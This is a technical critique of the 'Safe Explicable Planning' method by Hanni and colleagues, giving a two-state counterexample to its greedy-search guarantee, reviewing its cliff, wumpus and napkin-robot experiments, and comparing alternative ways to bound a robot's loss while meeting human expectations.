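### A counterexample to the greedy guarantee

The greedy search does not always return a member of the Pareto set, although Hanni and colleagues state as a theorem that it does. A counterexample needs only two states. Let the discount factor be 0.9 in both models and δ be 0.8. An exit ends the run and gives its reward immediately.

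| State and action | In the agent's model | In the human's model |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₁ | moves to s₂ | exits with 5 |
| s₁, a₂ | exits with 8.9 | moves to s₂ |
| s₂, b₁ | exits with 10 | exits with 4 |
| s₂, b₂ | returns to s₁ | exits with 10 |

The best policy in the agent's model is (a₁, b₁), which has value 9 from s₁ and 10 from s₂. The bounds are therefore 7.2 and 8. Pruning removes none of the four actions.

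| Policy | Agent's model, from s₁ and s₂ | Human's model, from s₁ and s₂ | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a₁, b₁) | 9, 10 | 5, 4 | Yes |
| (a₁, b₂) | 0, 0 | 5, 10 | No |
| (a₂, b₁) | 8.9, 10 | 3.6, 4 | Yes |
| (a₂, b₂) | 8.9, 8.01 | 9, 10 | Yes |

The greedy search starts at (a₁, b₁). Changing a₁ to a₂ lowers the value of s₁ in the human's model to 3.6, so the search rejects it. Changing b₁ to b₂ raises the value of s₂ in the human's model to 10, but in the agent's model the robot would then move between the two states forever and earn nothing. The search therefore stops at (a₁, b₁), even though (a₂, b₂) is safe and has nearly twice the value or more from each state in the human's model.

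The proof assumes that if a better safe policy exists, the search can improve its current policy by changing one action. Some single change does improve the policy in the human's model (here, b₂), but it may be unsafe until the robot also changes another action. The proof checks the safety of the better policy but not of the policy that results from the single change.

The exact search finds (a₂, b₂) by passing through (a₂, b₁), which is worse for the human but safe. Maximising an equally weighted sum also finds (a₂, b₂), which scores 8.95 from s₁ and about 9.0 from s₂, while (a₁, b₁) scores 7 from each. In this example, the weighted sum that *Safe Explicable Planning* criticises beats the greedy search and respects the bound. But it needs an exact solver, because a local search that changes one action at a time would also get stuck at (a₁, b₁), where either single change lowers the equally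 weighted sum averaged over the two starting states.

### When the best value is negative

When δ is below 1, no policy, not even the agent's optimal one, can meet the bound from a state where the best value is negative. Pruning then removes every action in that state. Because the bound has to hold from every state, one such state leaves the whole problem without a solution. This would happen in any task where the robot receives only negative rewards, such as a delivery in which it loses a point every minute.

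A designer can avoid this by allowing a fixed loss Δ instead:

V_A(π, s) ≥ V_A*(s) − Δ.

If the bound is V_A*(s) − Δ with Δ = 1, a best value of −10 gives a bound of −11, which the best policy meets. Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes which policies are safe, as long as the task cannot end early. Pruning and the exact search still work with this bound in place of δ × V_A*(s), because their correctness doesn't depend on the bound being a percentage. However, the designer must choose Δ in the units of the agent's rewards, and the same Δ can be strict in a state where much is at stake and lax in one where little is.

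### Cliffs, a wumpus and a napkin

Hanni and colleagues tested their searches in three simulated worlds, using a laptop. In two cliff worlds, of 4 by 5 and 4 by 100 cells, the agent can walk along the edge without slipping, but the human thinks it may fall, especially near the cliff. In the third world, the agent has to leave a 5 by 5 cave and can collect gold coins while a monster, the wumpus, moves towards it. A coin is worth 30, leaving the cave 100 and meeting the wumpus −100. The agent's moves are reliable, but the human thinks they sometimes go wrong.

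The table gives the number of policies that each search evaluated, with the time in minutes.

| World | δ | Exact search | Exact search with pruning | Policies in the Pareto set | Greedy search with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff | 0.95 | 8,448 (4.8) | 2,816 (1.7) | 1 | 10 (0.01) |
| Small cliff | 0.90 | about 169,000 (102) | about 149,000 (90) | 3 | 19 (0.01) |
| Large cliff | 0.95 | 1,846 (21) | 1,677 (18) | 3 | 30 (0.4) |
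| Large cliff | 0.90 | 2,268 (25) | 2,060 (25) | 2 | 27 (0.4) |
| Wumpus | 0.95 | 61 (0.9) | 13 (0.3) | 1 | 5 (0.1) |
| Wumpus | 0.90 | about 24,000 (359) | 729 (42) | 197 | 5 (0.2) |

The small cliff world has 16 states with four actions each, which makes about 4.3 billion policies. At the speed of the exact search, evaluating all of them would take more than four years, so evaluating even 169,000 saves most of that time. But a slightly looser bound can multiply the work many times. Pruning helped most in the wumpus world, where it cut six hours to 42 minutes. In the small cliff world at δ = 0.90, it saved only about a tenth.

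Hanni and colleagues compare their searches only with brute force, because earlier methods don't handle several models and a safety bound together. The experiments therefore measure how much computation it takes to find safe policies, but don't show how often a weighted sum would have broken the bound in the same worlds.

The two larger worlds were manageable only because the designer grouped their states by features such as the distance to the cliff or the direction of the wumpus. The large cliff world's 301 states became 10 clusters, and the wumpus world's 2,116 became 15. The robot has to take the same action in every state of a cluster. Hanni and colleagues claim their guarantees for grouped states only if a reasonable policy would act that way anyway, and leave the other cases for future work.

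In the cliff worlds, the agent's best policy followed the edge and the human's stayed as far from it as possible. The safe policies kept some distance from the edge without taking the whole detour. When several policies remained, Hanni and colleagues preferred the one with the fewest turns. The greedy search returned members of the Pareto set here, so it can work in practice despite the flaw in its guarantee.

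With 197 policies left in the wumpus world, the designer needs another criterion to choose one. Hanni and colleagues picked the policy that kept the greatest average distance from the wumpus. That policy collected both coins by a longer path, while the human expected the agent to stay well away and collect only one.

The rewards in this world show that a bound on return can be only loosely related to danger. Ignoring discounting and any penalty for moving, leaving with two coins returns 160, so a bound of 0.90 requires a return of at least 144. Leaving with one coin returns 130 and breaches the bound, even if the agent never comes near the wumpus. If the agent aims for both coins and risks meeting the wumpus before collecting any, the meeting lowers the return by 260, so the bound allows a chance of up to 16/260, or about 6%, that this happens. Hanni and colleagues suggest variability of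 behaviour as another safety criterion for future work.

The suggested δ of 90/94 (about 0.957) for the small cliff world also depends on leaving out the discount factor. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 100, and the shortest path takes six steps and the longest detour ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour's return is about 92% of the shortest path's, so this δ would rule it out. A designer who wants to permit the detour has to compute the ratio with the planner's discount factor.

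In a test, a physical robot had to fetch a napkin for someone sitting at a table. She expected the robot to put it beside her plate, but a vase of water restricted how its arm could move. The best plan in the robot's own model was to leave the napkin by the vase, farther from her. At δ = 0.85, the greedy search made the robot drive its base around to her side and put the napkin by the plate. The looser bound of δ = 0.80 allowed the robot to handle the vase, which made the task hazardous, so it moved the vase out of the way and delivered the napkin from where it stood. Both plans were worse in the robot's own model than leaving the napkin by the vase, but they gave her what she expected. The test shows that the planner can run on a real robot, but it didn't measure how people judged the robot's behaviour.

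### Learning with a separate safety limit

A bound on return treats a missed coin and a collision as the same kind of loss. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni and colleagues limit them separately. The agent maximises an explicability score under two constraints, one on safety and one on how far its return may fall below the best achievable in its own model. It can then give up a coin to meet the human's expectations without using any of its safety allowance.

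The method combines Explicable Policy Search, which uses people's answers to learn what they expect, with Constrained Policy Optimization, a learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps and tries to keep every new version within set limits. A learning method doesn't need to list policies, which is impossible when a robot's position and movements vary continuously. The method is also meant to reduce risk during learning, when an ordinary learner might discover a hazard by running into it.

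Hanni and colleagues tested the learning method on a physical robot and on simulated tasks from Safety Gym, a collection of environments with hazards. The method's safety constraint limits only the expected cost, so harmless runs can offset a dangerous one. If the cost is averaged over starting states, a policy can also meet the limit while being dangerous from some of them. *Safe Explicable Planning* has a requirement that rules this out, but the learning method handles larger problems.

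### Protecting the worst-served model

Another approach is to maximise the lower of the two values, min(V_A, V_H), so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight. This minimum equals the lowest weighted sum that any weight between 0 and 1 would give.

It gives the right answer when the robot hands over a box. With a full cup, location A is worth 0 in the agent's model and 10 in the human's, while B is worth 6 in both, so the robot uses B. With an empty cup, A is worth 10 in both, so the robot uses A.

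The worst-case objective still sets no bound in the agent's model. In the example of the robot with an efficient, a compromise and an expected policy, the bound in the agent's model is 8. The compromise is worth 8 in the agent's model and 1 in the human's, and it has the highest minimum of the three. But if the expected policy were worth 2 in the agent's model instead of 0, its minimum would be 2 and the robot would choose it, even though 2 is far below the bound. The choice also depends on the units of reward. If the rewards in the human's model are small enough, every policy with a positive value in the agent's model has a lower value in the human's, and the robot may just follow the human's expectations.

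Worst-case planning can be fast under an assumption called rectangularity, which in its simplest form lets an imagined opponent pick the transition probabilities independently for each action in each state. Grand-Clément explains how adapted versions of the usual algorithms then find an optimal policy efficiently. Two complete models don't have this property, and treating them as if they did can be very pessimistic. In the example with swapped actions, a₁ fails in model 2 and a₂ fails in model 1. If the opponent may choose separately for each action, it can make both fail. Every policy then has a guaranteed value of 0, although "a₁ first, then a₂" earns at least 1 in both original models.

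### Ordering the objectives, with some slack

*Safe Explicable Planning* first uses the agent's model to limit which policies are allowed, then uses the human's model to choose among them. Lexicographic methods order objectives in the same way. They optimise the most important objective, allow a small loss on it (the slack), and use that slack to improve the next. Hanni and colleagues took the idea of pruning from one such method, by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015).

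The difference is where the slack applies. *Safe Explicable Planning* judges complete policies, while a lexicographic method can judge actions one at a time. Suppose the agent may lose at most Δ in total. The planner keeps only actions that satisfy

Q_A*(s, a) ≥ V_A*(s) − (1 − γ) × Δ.

If every allowed action loses at most (1 − γ)Δ in the agent's model, the discounted losses add up to at most Δ, however those actions are combined. So the planner can run value iteration in the agent's model, discard the actions that lose more than this, and run value iteration again in the human's model. The resulting policy meets the bound from every state, and finding it takes little more computation than solving two ordinary MDPs. The method works even if the models have different transitions or discount factors, because the safety test uses only the agent's model.

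Hanni and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend lexicographic methods to different models. This two-stage procedure does so for one bound in the agent's model and one objective in the human's, but it may reject many safe policies because it has to assume that the robot might repeat the same sacrifice at every step. On the clifftop, a limit of Δ = 18 on the total loss allows a loss of 1.8 per step. The inland route loses 9 at the start, so the planner discards it, although the robot makes this choice only once and stays well within the total.

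In the example with two states, setting Δ to 1.8 satisfies both of the original bounds and allows a loss of 0.18 per step. Action b₂ loses 1.9, so the planner discards it and ends at (a₁, b₁). The greedy search ends at the same policy, so both methods are safe here but miss the better policy.

Hanni and colleagues describe the earlier pruning rule in percentage form, with 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − δ) in place of δ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 0.8, this gives a threshold of 0.98. They note that the rule can discard actions that safe policies need. In percentage form it can also allow unsafe policies. Suppose a robot must take twelve steps to a goal, and at each step it may use an action with a 2% chance of ending the run with nothing. Each such action passes the test, but using one at every step leaves only 0.98¹², or 78%, of the best value, which is below the 80% bound. Fixed losses don't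 have this problem, because their discounted total can't exceed Δ.

A planner can also postpone ordering the objectives. *PO-RRT* (2026), a thesis on path planning, argues against using a single weighted sum because it mixes safety with other goals. Its planner grows a tree of sampled positions and stores a set of Pareto optimal cost vectors at each position instead of one score. A designer can then compare complete paths before setting a limit. This helps when a reasonable δ is hard to guess in advance, but the planner only trades off several costs and doesn't deal with two beliefs about what actions do.

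### A guarantee in every model

In research on multiple-environment MDPs, a single policy must often reach a stated level in each of several models. For an agent and a human, this means setting one floor in the agent's model and another in the human's. With δ = 0.8 in each model, the floors in the clifftop example are 72 and 64.8, and only the inland route meets both. Requiring both floors prevents the two failures that Hanni and colleagues describe, provided that some policy can meet them.

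Often no policy meets the floors in both models. In the example with the efficient, compromise and expected policies, a floor at 80% of the best value in each model would require a value of at least 8 in both. The two values never add up to more than 10, even if the agent chooses among the policies at random, so the designer has to lower one of the floors. If the agent's model is true and its bound prevents injuries, the designer should lower the floor in the human's model first, which matches the ordering in *Safe Explicable Planning*.

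How hard it is to find such a policy depends on the guarantee. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) studies goals about what happens infinitely often, such as always returning to a charger. It shows that deciding whether policies can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired in every model is PSPACE-complete in general, but takes polynomial time when the number of models is fixed. With one agent and one human there are two models, so a planner can decide this efficiently.

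Requiring near-certain success in the human's model may be a mistake, though. If she believes that every robot slips now and then, no policy will meet that requirement in her model, however carefully the real robot walks. With limits such as 80%, or with discounted returns, the designer faces the harder problems that arise when the two models have different transitions.

### When the agent's own model is wrong

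All these bounds in the agent's model assume that the model is correct. Suppose the human at the clifftop is right, and the robot has a one-in-five chance of slipping on the edge. The robot's model still values the edge at 90 and the inland route at 81. With δ = 0.95, *Safe Explicable Planning* rules out the inland route as unsafe and sends the robot along the edge, a route whose true value is 54. The human expected the inland route, and a weighted sum would have chosen it at any weight below 0.75 on the agent's model.

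A looser bound would have prevented this. At δ = 0.8, the bound allows the inland route, which is the better choice under the human's model. A strict bound makes the robot rely more on its own model, which increases the danger when that model is the mistaken one.

How far a value can be off depends on the errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose that for every action, the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability, and that possible values lie in a range of width R. The value of any policy is then off by at most

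γ × ε × R/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1% and a range of 200 (from −100 to 100), this comes to 18. If the best policy in the model has a value of 90 there, its true value might be only 72. The best true value might be as high as 100, in which case a safety bound of 0.8 would require at least 80. So even the policy that looks best in the model is not guaranteed to meet the bound. The formula allows for an error at every step, but on the clifftop only one step is in doubt, and a 1% chance of slipping there lowers the value by only 1.8.

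A designer who knows which probabilities are uncertain can get a more useful guarantee by giving the agent a range for them and applying the bound to the worst case. If the chance of slipping may be anything from 0 to 5%, the edge route is worth at least 0.9 × (100 − 200 × 0.05) = 81, the same as the inland route. Both routes are then allowed even with δ = 0.95, and the robot goes inland because the human expects it to. The two models keep their separate roles, since the range describes what the agent doesn't know about the world and the human's model is still used only to rank the safe policies.

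The guarantee holds only if the range contains the truth, and the human may know something that the designer left out. *Safe Explicable Planning* has no way to use her belief as evidence about the ground. Adding a lower bound in her model would at least reveal the conflict. With δ = 0.95 in the agent's model, only the edge route passes, and with 0.8 in hers, only the inland route does. The planner would then find no acceptable route, and someone could inspect the cliff before the robot sets out.
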